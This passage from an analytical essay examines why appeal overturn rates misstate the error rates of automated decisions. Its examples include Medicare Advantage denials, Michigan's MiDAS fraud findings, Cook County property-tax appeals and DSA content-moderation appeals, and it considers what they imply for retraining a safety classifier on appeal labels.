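| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

The ranges overlap so much that the nursing denials could be the most accurate, even though they look far worse when judged by overturn rate. That rate also varies between insurers, from 14% to 86% for rehabilitation alone.

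Half of the nursing requests went through naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials when patients appealed. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from LeadingAge, a group that represents care providers, notes that naviHealth uses an algorithm and treats the 97% as a measure of how often such tools are wrong. This confuses the overturn rate among appealed denials with the error rate among all denials. If patients appealed naviHealth's denials at the overall rate of 18%, the figure shows only that about 17% of all its denials were wrong, and even that assumes every overturn corrected an error.

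TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports that the inspector general's office stressed that it could not determine whether the denials were appropriate. The office plans to read a sample of case files to examine how insurers review such requests. Some audits do not address whether denials are appropriate. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, November 2026) describes a review in which UnitedHealth checked how it develops its medical policies but not how it applies them to patients.

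### A random sample of denials from June 2019

HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) estimates how often 15 of the largest insurers denied requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. The office obtained a list of every denial that these insurers issued from June 1 to June 7, 2019, and drew 250 prior-authorization denials at random. It excluded three as ineligible and reviewed the case files for the remaining 247, which represented 12,273 denials.

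The office used a stratified sample, dividing the insurers into groups and drawing cases separately from each. It took relatively few cases from the insurers with the most denials, to spare them paperwork, and gave those cases more weight. Each sampled denial from the two insurers with the most denials represented about 104 denials, and each one from the nine insurers with the fewest represented about 21.

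Medical billing experts compared each file with the coverage rules. When the answer depended on medical need, a physician read the patient's records, and the office counted the treatment as necessary only if a panel of three physicians agreed. By this standard, 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met the rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%).

Many of these denials came from criteria that the insurers had added themselves. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such limit, and the physicians concluded from the patient's records that a cane alone was unsafe. In other cases the insurer asked for documents it didn't need or already had, then denied the request when they didn't arrive.

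The office also found that within three months, insurers had reversed 2.8% of the denials, or about a fifth of the denied requests that met the rules. Most of these reversals followed an appeal. Among the sampled requests that met the rules, insurers reversed every denial that somebody appealed. The patients in the other four-fifths did not appeal, but they might well have won if they had. KFF suggests that people may not know they can appeal, or may find the process intimidating.

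### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to identify fraud and assess penalties, often with no human involvement. Government Technology reports that the penalties were four times the disputed benefits, the highest in the country, and that the state collected them by taking wages and tax refunds.

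Even so, few people appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) counts 4,955 fraud cases from this period that led to an appeal and 62,784 in which the accused never appealed, so about 7% were appealed.

Many of the accused probably didn't know they had anything to appeal. State auditors found that the agency kept sending notices to addresses where earlier letters had been undeliverable, and that it gave people too little detail to defend themselves, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*. *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, from the Michigan AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, adds that the computer posted messages to obscure online accounts, often after a delay of six months or more. People who had since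 found work would have had little reason to check those accounts.

The deadline for appeals then shut out people who learned of the accusation late. One claimant, Lucente, discovered the fraud penalties only when he phoned to ask how much he owed, according to the case on FindLaw. The agency rejected his appeal as late eight days after he filed it. A judge eventually accepted his excuse for the delay but still upheld the agency's orders. People who did appeal in time could face a long wait. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the queue for a hearing peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

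Claimants who got a hearing usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that state auditors found only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed. The article calls this a 92% error rate, which again treats appealed cases as typical. In Michigan Public (2015), a lawyer for claimants similarly estimated, from cases the lawyer had seen, that more than 90% of the accused were innocent.

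In 2016 and 2017, under pressure from Congress and the state legislature, the agency reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. It started with cases that the computer had decided alone. Of the first 22,427, it found that 20,965 (93%) were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The final results were somewhat less extreme:

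| How the agency made the finding | Unappealed findings | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The investigators may account for some of the difference between 85% and 44%, but the agency did not choose at random which cases to refer to them. If it referred the more suspicious ones, the computer's findings in those cases would have been right more often even without an investigator. The agency still reversed nearly half of the findings that involved an investigator.

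### Similar appeal records, different error rates

Appeal figures for the 2019 sample should come from the same year, because the appeal rate and the rules have changed since. KFF notes that a federal rule now bars Medicare Advantage insurers from using prior authorization to give less coverage than traditional Medicare, a common fault in the sampled denials. In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials, and insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that were appealed. The table uses overturn rates of 80% for Medicare Advantage and 92% for Michigan, and counts every overturned denial as a corrected error.

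| | Medicare Advantage, 2019 | Michigan, 2013–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions appealed | 7.5% | 7% |
| Appeals that succeeded | More than 80% | 92% |
| Error rates that these figures allow | 6% to 99% | 7% to 99% |
| Error rate among unappealed decisions | About 11% | 70% |
| Error rate among all decisions | 13% | About 72% |

The two allowed ranges are almost identical, so an analyst with only the appeal records could not have told the programs apart. The Medicare result is near the bottom of its range. Michigan's 72% is high in its range, and the 85% for findings made by computer alone is even closer to the top.

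The two managers' shortcuts from the running example fail here too. Counting every unappealed decision as correct gives an error rate of 6% for the insurers, half the true rate, and 7% for Michigan, a tenth of the true rate. Using the overturn rate as the error rate gives more than 80% for the insurers, about six times the true rate, and 92% for Michigan, about 20 percentage points too high.

By the overturn-rate formula, the two programs must have differed in who appealed. In Michigan, most findings were wrong to begin with, so almost any group of appellants would have had a high success rate. Notice failures, such as letters sent to the wrong address, also kept people from appealing whether or not they were guilty, so the lack of an appeal was no evidence either way about the finding. A Medicare Advantage denial usually involves a doctor's office that can appeal if it thinks the case is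 strong. When no one appeals, that is at least weak evidence that the denial was sound, although about one in nine unappealed denials in the sample was not.

The contrast holds even at the top of the Medicare estimate's confidence interval, where 19% of the requests that insurers denied met the rules, still far below 70%. The inspector general, the insurers and Michigan's agency may not all have been counting the same kind of error, which is a more serious reason to doubt the comparison.

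### What a reversal means

An insurer may deny a request because a test result is missing, then approve it when the doctor sends the result with the appeal. Both decisions can be right on the evidence available at the time. *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, raised this objection to the June 2026 reports, and KFF also allows for it. The article also quotes health policy researcher Miranda Yaver, who wants insurers to give a reason for each reversal so that outsiders can separate bad denials from incomplete requests. But new documents don't prove that the first decision was sound. In one sampled case, an insurer approved a cancer patient's scan five weeks late, after the doctor appealed and sent more information. The inspector general's physicians judged that the original request had been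 sufficient.

Insurers may also reverse denials they think were correct. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF points out that losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. Reversing the denial can be the safer choice, especially if few patients appeal. In the 2025 figures, large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, neither of which automatically sends upheld denials to an independent reviewer. The patients and services also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

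The 2019 figures allow a rough check on how many overturns corrected a wrongful denial. People appealed 7.5% of denials. In the random sample, 2.8% of denials were of requests that met the coverage rules and that insurers went on to approve within three months. If insurers had overturned only denials of that kind, about 37% of appeals would have succeeded, but more than 80% did. The sampling error is large (the 37% could be anything from 19% to 76%), and the appeal figures cover more insurers, a longer period and partial reversals. Still, many successful appeals, perhaps half or more, seem to have been for requests that the inspector general's reviewers would not have counted as wrongly denied. If so, the 9% minimum for 2024 is too high, because it rests on the assumption that every overturn corrected an error.

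The 13% figure is also uncertain because the inspector general measured denials against Medicare's coverage rules, while federal officials let insurers add clinical criteria that do not contradict those rules. The officials' guidance on such criteria was so vague that the inspector general's office could not tell whether some of the denials were permissible. For example, an insurer that required an X-ray before a CT scan may have departed from standard Medicare practice without breaking any rule. The reviewers also relied on the records that insurers chose to submit.

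The Michigan cases are even more ambiguous, because a fraud finding means both that the agency overpaid someone and that the person intended to deceive it. According to the agency's summary of the review, in most reversals the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. Lucente contested only the fraud, and conceded that he had been ineligible for four months of benefits.

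Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a more detailed breakdown of reversals, made about halfway through the review of cases with some staff involvement. Only 5% of the reversals were for cases in which the agency had not overpaid anyone. In 15%, staff reached the claimant and learned something new. The largest group, 72%, resulted from how the agency had estimated wages. Employers report wages by the quarter, and the agency had spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives her $600 in every week, so she appears to have hidden wages.

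The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. The agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. The 70% is the share of findings that the agency could not support. The share of accused people who had done nothing wrong is probably lower, because some whose findings were reversed may have hidden earnings. The method was still a fault in the system, because it produced accusations without evidence of what anyone had earned in a given week.

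These distinctions matter when training a model on the reversals. Flagging a claimant who was overpaid by mistake is a false positive for a fraud model but a true positive for an overpayment model. If engineers recorded every reversal as "nothing wrong", the retrained model would learn to overlook overpayments. A reversal that depended on a new medical record causes a similar problem, because the label reflects information the model did not have at the time of its decision. To avoid such errors, engineers would need to know the reason for each reversal, which an overturn count does not include.

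Neither check looked for improper payments that had been missed, which can be expensive. In its reply to the June 2026 reports, AHIP cited an earlier inspector-general estimate that Medicare had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion for care that was not reasonable and necessary.

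## Property-tax appeals: who contests a decision and who does not

American local governments tax homes in proportion to an assessed value, an official's estimate of what the home would sell for. Owners who think the estimate is too high can appeal. These appeals are a good place to study who contests a decision, because every owner receives an assessment. Many homes also sell, so researchers can compare the assessment with a sale price whether or not the owner appealed.

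### The decision to appeal

Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024), in *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, write the owner's choice as an inequality. In simplified form, someone who knows of a decision and knows how to contest it will appeal if

p × s > c

Here p is the owner's estimate of the chance of winning, s is the tax saved by winning, and c is the burden of appealing in time, fees and stress. For an owner who doesn't know that appeals exist, c is effectively infinite. The same is true for an owner who never hears of the decision, like the people in Michigan whose notices went to old addresses.

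Suppose an assessor overvalues two Chicago homes by 10%, one worth $1 million and the other $150,000. At the city's 2022 effective tax rate of about 1.69%, a successful appeal saves the first owner $1,690 a year and the second about $254. If both have an even chance of winning and put the cost of appealing at $200, one year's expected savings are $845 and $127, so only the first owner appeals. The first owner would contest any error above about 2.4%, while the second would contest only errors above about 16%.

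Whether someone appeals depends on how much is at stake and how hard it is to appeal, as well as on the merits of the case. Wrongly blocked people tend to have a better chance of winning, which is why appeals disproportionately involve real mistakes, but high stakes or an easy appeals process can also produce hopeless appeals and abusive complaints.

Holz and colleagues studied racial inequality in property-tax appeals among homeowners in Indianapolis. Only 40% of Black and Hispanic owners knew before the study that they could appeal, compared with 64% of other owners. Without help from the researchers, Black and Hispanic owners were 16% less likely than other owners to appeal, although they expected larger savings and were more likely to say they wanted to appeal.

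The researchers randomly gave some owners information about the average savings, others that information and a step-by-step guide, and a third group both plus insurance that paid out if an appeal saved less than $75. Adding the insurance raised the appeal rate of minority owners by 14.4 percentage points. It had no such effect on other owners, who responded to the information instead. Holz and colleagues infer that minority owners expected the county to treat them unfairly (a low p in the inequality), because they responded to a payment from the researchers, which could not depend on race, but not to the prospect of savings from the county. Women were 43% less likely than men to appeal, but learning the average savings more than tripled their appeal rate and closed the gap.

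The help led more owners in both racial groups to appeal, but only non-minority owners won more appeals. Holz and colleagues attribute this to discrimination by assessors. In a separate experiment, assessors were also less likely to answer minority owners' requests for help. Weaker cases among the new appellants could have contributed. If discrimination is the explanation, some of the "upheld" rulings are wrong, and a model trained on them would learn the reviewers' bias.

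*My Taxes Are Too Darn High* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2025) also found that both expected savings and the trouble of filing affect who protests. But making appeals easier for everyone does not necessarily make filing rates more equal across groups. In a Dallas County experiment reported in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026), an AI chatbot raised the filing rate from 41.4% to 50.5%, but the gains were smaller among minority households, less-educated households and those with cheaper homes.

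The chance of winning can also depend on the model. Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, study job applicants who apply only if a screening model's published precision for their group is at least as high as their cost of being tested. Something similar could happen with appeals. If an operator publishes success rates and one group's rate is low, members of that group may stop appealing. The operator would then get no labels to show whether later blocks against them are wrong.

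### Priest and Klein on the selection of disputes

Legal scholars have debated a similar problem with lawsuits for four decades. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) argued that the cases that go to trial are not a random sample of disputes, because whether the parties settle depends in part on the merits.

Their model, as Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set it out, places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. The plaintiff wins every case beyond a certain point. Both sides know where that point is, but each estimates the position of its own case with some random error. The plaintiff won't settle for less than a trial seems likely to bring, and the defendant won't pay more than a trial seems likely to cost. They go to court when no sum satisfies both:

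P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins. J is the damages, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, and S is their combined cost of settling.

Suppose going to trial instead of settling would cost the two sides an extra 20% of the damages in total. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard, he puts his chance of winning at 50%. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation more favorable to the defense puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. The gap of 34 points exceeds 20, so they go to trial. If both estimates shift two standard deviations in the defendant's favor, they fall to about 2% and 0.1%, and the two sides settle because the gap is only about 2 points. Most trials are therefore close cases. As the estimates become more accurate, only the closest cases go to trial,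 and the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50% whatever the other disputes look like.

That last, famous prediction has held up much less well than the general claim about selection. Lee and Klerman (2016) were the first to prove it, and it strictly holds only in the limit where errors and trials both disappear. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to that limit because only about 1% of cases reached trial. But courts dispose of many cases on motions, and a better estimate of the settlement rate is about two-thirds. The prediction also requires both sides to have equal stakes.

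Another objection is that one side often knows more than the other. Defendants who know they are at fault will tend to accept a settlement offer. The defendants who go to trial are therefore harder to beat, and plaintiffs win a smaller share of trials than they would if every dispute went to court. Steven Shavell showed that any win rate is possible in models of this kind.

The evidence mostly supports the general claim. Klerman and Lee think the best test is a study of medical malpractice in which experts read the files of both settled and tried claims. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims that did not. But *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) reports that in New York the average settlement was very close to the average judgment, which may mean selection there was weak.

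Appeals against an oversight model usually involve no bargaining, so there is little reason to expect an overturn rate near 50%. Defendants with a hopeless defense settle, which removes their cases from the court record, but an obviously wrongful block is attractive to appeal because it offers the best chance of winning. Overturn rates of 80% or 92%, as in Medicare Advantage and Michigan, are compatible with this. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* fits these appeals more closely, because it explains the selection of lawsuits by differences in how burdensome potential plaintiffs find it to sue.

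### Who appeals in Cook County

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, publishes its assessments and appeals. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) analyzes 3.7 million annual records of residential properties from 2021 to 2024. Its regressions relate appeals to a property's assessed value and to the Black and Hispanic share of its neighborhood's population. They compare properties within the same township and year and adjust for property type.

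| | Average | If the assessment is 2.7 times as high | If the neighborhood is all minority instead of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner appeals | 13.4% | +6.5 points | −5.4 points |
| Appellant hires an agent | 62% | No clear difference | −12.4 points |
| Appeal succeeds | 50% | +22.9 points | +7.7 points |
| Average cut per appeal | 4.6% | +3.0 points | +2.1 points |

(The first column of differences uses a factor of 2.7 because the regressions measure value in logarithms, and one unit corresponds to that ratio.)

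The column for minority neighborhoods fits the inequality well. If appealing is harder for owners there, only those with strong cases will do it, so they should appeal less often and win more often. The figures for expensive homes fit less well. Their owners have more at stake and should be willing to bring weaker cases, yet they win far more often. This may be partly because Liu measures a home's value by its assessment, so an inflated assessment makes the home look more valuable and also gives its owner a better case. Liu doesn't observe over-assessment among owners who didn't appeal, and so can't tell how far low appeal rates reflect fewer errors.

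In *The Assessment Gap*, Avenancio-León and Howard (2022) matched Cook County appeals from 2002 to 2015 with mortgage records that give the owner's race, then compared individual owners in the same year within areas of about 1,200 people. Black owners were 1.1% less likely to appeal. When they appealed, they were 2.2 percentage points less likely to win, against an average success rate of 67%. When they won, their assessments fell by 0.48 points less than the average cut of 12%.

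This is consistent with Liu's finding that appeals from minority neighborhoods succeed more often. Those neighborhoods may have more errors to correct, while Black owners still do worse than their white neighbors. The two findings also cover different periods.

Each year's appeals widened the racial gap in assessments by about 0.2%. Over 14 years, the typical length of ownership, that adds up to 2.8%, or roughly half of the gap between Black and white owners in the same neighborhood. This rough calculation assumes that each year's advantage carries over to the next.

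Avenancio-León and Howard also cite a 2013 study by Daniel McMillen, who found that appeals made Cook County's assessments more regressive, meaning that cheaper homes were assessed at a higher share of their value. This happened largely because few appeals came from the most over-assessed properties. That pattern is especially bad for a model that learns from appeals, because it gets few labels for the largest errors.

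### Two groups in the running example

In the running example, people appeal 20% of 400 wrongful blocks. Suppose these blocks are split equally between two groups of users. Group A sees an appeal button and appeals 35% of its wrongful blocks. Group B reaches the chatbot through another company's app, where the button is hard to find, and appeals 5%. The operator still gets 80 overturned blocks, but 70 come from group A and 10 from group B, a ratio of 7 to 1 even though both groups had the same number of wrongful blocks.

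Suppose the 600 correct blocks also fall equally on the two groups, and both appeal 5% of them as before.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks | 200 | 200 |
| Correct blocks | 300 | 300 |
| Error rate among blocks | 40% | 40% |
| Appeals that succeed | 70 of 85 | 10 of 25 |
| Overturn rate | 82% | 40% |
| Wrongful blocks nobody appeals | 130 | 190 |

A manager who compares overturn rates will conclude that the classifier treats group A twice as badly as group B. Group B's overturn rate happens to equal its error rate, but the manager could not learn that from the appeal records.

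If engineers retrain the classifier with every unappealed block labeled as harmful, 65% of group A's wrongly blocked requests and 95% of group B's get a false label. The training data would provide some signal to stop blocking group A's acceptable requests and almost none to stop blocking group B's. An operator that knew both appeal rates could reweight the overturned blocks, but each of group B's ten labels would have to stand for 20 requests.

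### Why Cook County's reform survived its appeals

Unequal appeals don't always do much damage. Until 2018 Cook County valued homes with simple regressions for each township plus undocumented manual adjustments, and it overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. In 2021 it introduced a machine-learning model with much more detailed location data, starting in Chicago. Liu asks whether appeals, which favor expensive homes, undid the new model's improvement.

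The data are 176,567 sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2022. Liu compares Chicago with suburbs that the new model had not yet reached. With the quarters after the reform pooled, the regression is

ln(A/P) = α + (b + δR)·ln P + (g + ρR)·m + ε

A is the assessor's estimate of the home's market value, P is its sale price, m is the neighborhood's minority share, and R is 1 for Chicago sales after the reform and 0 otherwise. The level α is separate for each township and quarter, and the slopes b and g can also vary by township and by quarter. ε is the remaining error.

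In 2020 Chicago's price slope was −0.43, so a home that sold for 2.7 times as much as another had an assessment-to-price ratio about 35% lower. The coefficient δ, which measures how much the reform flattened that slope, is 0.216, or about half the slope. The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of sales suggests, because the county reassesses in only three large regions. At equal prices, homes in minority neighborhoods had lower ratios before the reform, and a positive ρ means that this difference shrank.

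Owners can appeal first to the assessor and then to a Board of Review, whose value determines the tax bill. Liu ran the regression on the values at each stage:

| Value used | δ (price) | ρ (minority share) | Sales with a changed value | Average cut, all sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before appeals | 0.216 | 0.130 | – | – |
| After appeals to the assessor | 0.219 | 0.137 | 9.8% | 0.47% |
| After the Board of Review | 0.216 | 0.139 | 15.1% | 1.19% |

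Appeals barely changed the gain because the cuts they produced were too small. These cuts averaged 1.19% across all sales, while the reform lowered the assessment of a $200,000 home by about 19% relative to that of a $543,000 home. Appeals had also made little difference to the price slope before the reform, since it was about −0.43 at every stage in 2020.

The county also fits its model to sale prices, not to the results of appeals, so the model can use sales to estimate home values even on a street where nobody appeals. If the county had trained the model on successful appeals instead, most of the corrections would have come from owners who were likely to appeal and win, and the model could have carried their advantage into the next assessment of every similar home. An operator whose only labels come from appeals faces the same risk.

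Even then, the skew matters less if both groups' wrongful blocks have the same cause. In the running example, if the classifier blocks harmless questions from both groups because they contain the word "poison", group A's 70 labels can correct the mistake for everyone. But if it blocks group B's harmless questions because they contain slang that group A never uses, only group B's ten labels can help correct the mistake.

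## Social media moderation: appeals by authors and reports by other users

A social media moderation model can get labels on both wrongful removals and some of the harmful posts it missed, because authors can appeal removals and other users can report harmful posts they come across. Property tax appeals are more one-sided, since few homeowners tell an assessor that their assessment is too low. However, the moderation model gets these labels only where somebody has a reason to complain.

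### What reports add to appeals

Suppose the numbers in the running example describe posts instead of chatbot requests. Authors appeal as before. Other users report 10% of the harmful posts that stay up. They also report 0.5% of the acceptable posts that stay up, because those posts annoyed them.

| Outcome | Posts | Appeals | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful block | 400 | 80 | – |
| Correct block | 600 | 30 | – |
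| Miss | 1,400 | – | 140 |
| Correct pass | 97,600 | – | 488 |

The platform now has labels for all four outcomes, but they are still a skewed sample. Users are 20 times as likely to report a harmful post as an acceptable one, but acceptable posts are so much more common that only 22% of the reports (140 of 628) are right. The labelled harmful posts include 30 that the classifier blocked and 140 that it missed, so it appears to catch 18% of harmful posts. The true figure is 30%, and with appeals alone it appeared to be 100%.

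A post also gets reported only if someone who sees it objects. Suppose half of the 1,400 missed posts are in closed groups whose members joined to see such posts and do not report them. All 140 reports then concern the other 700 posts, and the closed groups produce no labels. Scams can also go unreported, because a victim who still believes the offer has no reason to report it.

Facebook (2019) acknowledged that people sometimes see harmful content more because nobody detected or reported it than because the platform was slow to remove it. The company therefore samples views to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. This sample can include posts that nobody reported.

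### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives users the right to contest moderation decisions. In its first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own channels, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced a platform's own terms, so the platform that ruled on an appeal had usually also written the rule.

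Large platforms now publish these figures in a common format, which the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) describes. A blogger, Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, tallied the reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed 39% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. The rates for individual services varied enormously:

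| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The reversal rate is a poor substitute for an error rate, although Maynard calls it the closest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded one. A lower reversal rate at YouTube than at TikTok could mean that YouTube makes fewer mistakes, that its users file more hopeless complaints, or that its reviewers are less willing to reverse a decision.

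Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates from labelled samples that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. If 9% of removals are wrong and 30% of appeals succeed, as in the Commission's total, the odds formula implies that authors of wrongly removed posts appeal about four times as often as authors of rightly removed ones. This is only a rough illustration, because Meta's estimate is global and the 30% covers many platforms in the EU.

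TikTok's figures are harder to reconcile. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million as platform details 112 million content* reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, and that 97.6% of its automated decisions proved accurate. If the other 2.4% were the error rate for all removals, fewer than 3 million would have been wrongful. Yet in Maynard's tally TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. Since successful appeals outnumber the estimated mistakes, the two figures must cover different decisions or use different standards. Some complaints may concern suspended accounts, for example.

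### When the reviewer is wrong

Suppose that reviewers, who never err in the running example so far, instead misjudge one case in ten, whatever the right answer is. Among the posts whose authors appeal, they restore 72 of the 80 that were wrongly removed and 3 of the 30 that were rightly removed. Only 4% of the reversals are mistaken (3 of 75), compared with 23% of the upheld removals (8 of 35).

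The same reviewers do worse with reports, because most reports are unfounded. They confirm 126 of the 140 valid reports and about 49 of the 488 invalid ones, so 28% of the new "harmful" labels are false. They also dismiss 14 valid reports, and each dismissal becomes a label that confirms the classifier's mistake.

Real reviewers' standards can shift too. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which affect how people label the samples. If that is right, the estimate grew by about half without any change in what users posted. When Meta measures the accuracy of its removals, it sometimes has two people label a case and a third break ties, which reduces careless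 errors but not errors that all three share.

### What outside reviewers found

Under the DSA, users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. One of the largest is Appeals Centre Europe, which decides whether a platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. It also accepts disputes from people who want a platform to remove someone else's post.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the platform did not supply the content and the centre ruled for the user by default. Those rulings carry no information about whether the platform was right. The results look very different without them:

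| Dispute | Decided after review | Overturned after review | Decided by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Platform left content up | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Platform suspended an account | Under 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

Users won 88% of all decisions, including defaults. In Maynard's tally, outside bodies ruled against platforms in 85.5% of disputes in the second half of 2025. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may reach this stage, or that platforms may be too generous to themselves in the first review. Default rulings are probably another reason, and they may make up a large share of the 85.5%.

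*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a Berlin dispute settlement body whose staff co-wrote the article, found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified. But in disputes over restricted content that User Rights expected the platform to provide, it decided 66% of them on the basis that information was missing, almost always for the complainant. When it carried out a substantive legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1% of cases.

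Even the 52% for removals depends on which cases the platforms made reviewable. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 306 of the roughly 590 removals it could examine, out of nearly 1,800 disputes. The overturn rate for all the disputes could be anywhere from 17%, if the platforms were right in every case it could not examine, to 84%, if they were wrong in every one. These disputes are also a tiny, self-selected part of all removals. Many of the users had probably already lost an appeal to the platform, so the sample would be missing the most easily recognized mistakes.

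Missing content is less of a problem for posts that stayed up, because the centre can often follow a link and view them. But complainants choose which decisions to dispute. Three organizations that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,150 disputes that the centre reviewed, and won 68% of those they brought. Across all complainants, the centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave up alleged hate speech but only 48% of decisions to leave up other content. The overall overturn rate of 63% therefore depends heavily on what the organizations chose to pursue.

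Such groups find posts that ordinary users miss or ignore. The Slovak association digiQ submitted mostly Slovak-language hate speech that the platforms' filters had missed or the platforms had never assessed, and it won 84% of its reviewed disputes. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, another organization filed hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram, and the centre ruled against Meta in all 20 that it had reviewed. A classifier trained on these rulings would learn a lot about racist abuse of footballers but little about abuse that no organization monitors.

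Platforms' own rulings on such complaints can be very different. *Report Appeals*, from Tumblr's owner Automattic, covers appeals against the company's decisions on earlier reports. Automattic granted none of 161 appeals and classed 159 as invalid.

The outside bodies' rulings aren't binding, and a platform that rejects one is unlikely to train on it. Eder and colleagues report that almost 90% of User Rights cases involving TikTok ended in line with that body's recommendation, compared with about 13% of those involving Meta's platforms.

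### Unfounded complaints and coordinated reports

Some people complain to wear moderators down or to silence an opponent. The DSA therefore provides for platforms to stop processing complaints and reports from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. By Maynard's count, platforms issued 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, 92% of them at YouTube, but only 438 for unfounded reports.

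Suspensions save reviewers' time, but they also cut off every later label from the same person, including labels on real mistakes. The platform also decides which complaints were unfounded. Suppose reviewers misread a dialect and reject half of its speakers' valid appeals. Among speakers who appealed three wrongful removals, one in eight would lose all three appeals and might then look like someone who repeatedly files unfounded complaints.

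The 438 suspensions don't show that false reporting is rare. A platform can ignore a bad report without suspending anyone, and a coordinated campaign can spread its reports over hundreds of accounts so that none files often enough to qualify as a repeat offender.

Such a campaign can also exploit reviewer error. Suppose ten people report the same acceptable post, and each report goes to a different reviewer with a 10% chance of wrongly removing it. If the reviewers err independently, the chance that at least one of them removes the post is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The platform can reduce this to 10% by merging duplicate reports into one review. Using the number of reports as a training label would be worse, because the campaign could then determine the training labels directly.

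### Making appeals harder

Platforms can also discourage frivolous appeals by making it take more effort to appeal. The Reddit experiment described earlier tested who gives up by requiring some banned users to fill in a form before moderators saw their appeal. The form had three open questions and a short exercise in labelling comments. It took a median of under five minutes, but 70% of the users who were required to complete it did not do so.

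Atreja and colleagues used an automatic scorer to identify users whose first message was abusive. Of these users, 9% completed the form, compared with 33% of the others. Abusive messages made up 3.8% of the appeals moderators saw from the group given the form and 13.2% of those from the control group.

People with better prospects were also more likely to complete the form. The researchers trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict success from the wording of the first message. When the predicted chance of success was ten percentage points higher, the odds of completing the form were 40% higher. But the prediction reflects what persuaded moderators in the past, so it would also reproduce any unfairness in their decisions.

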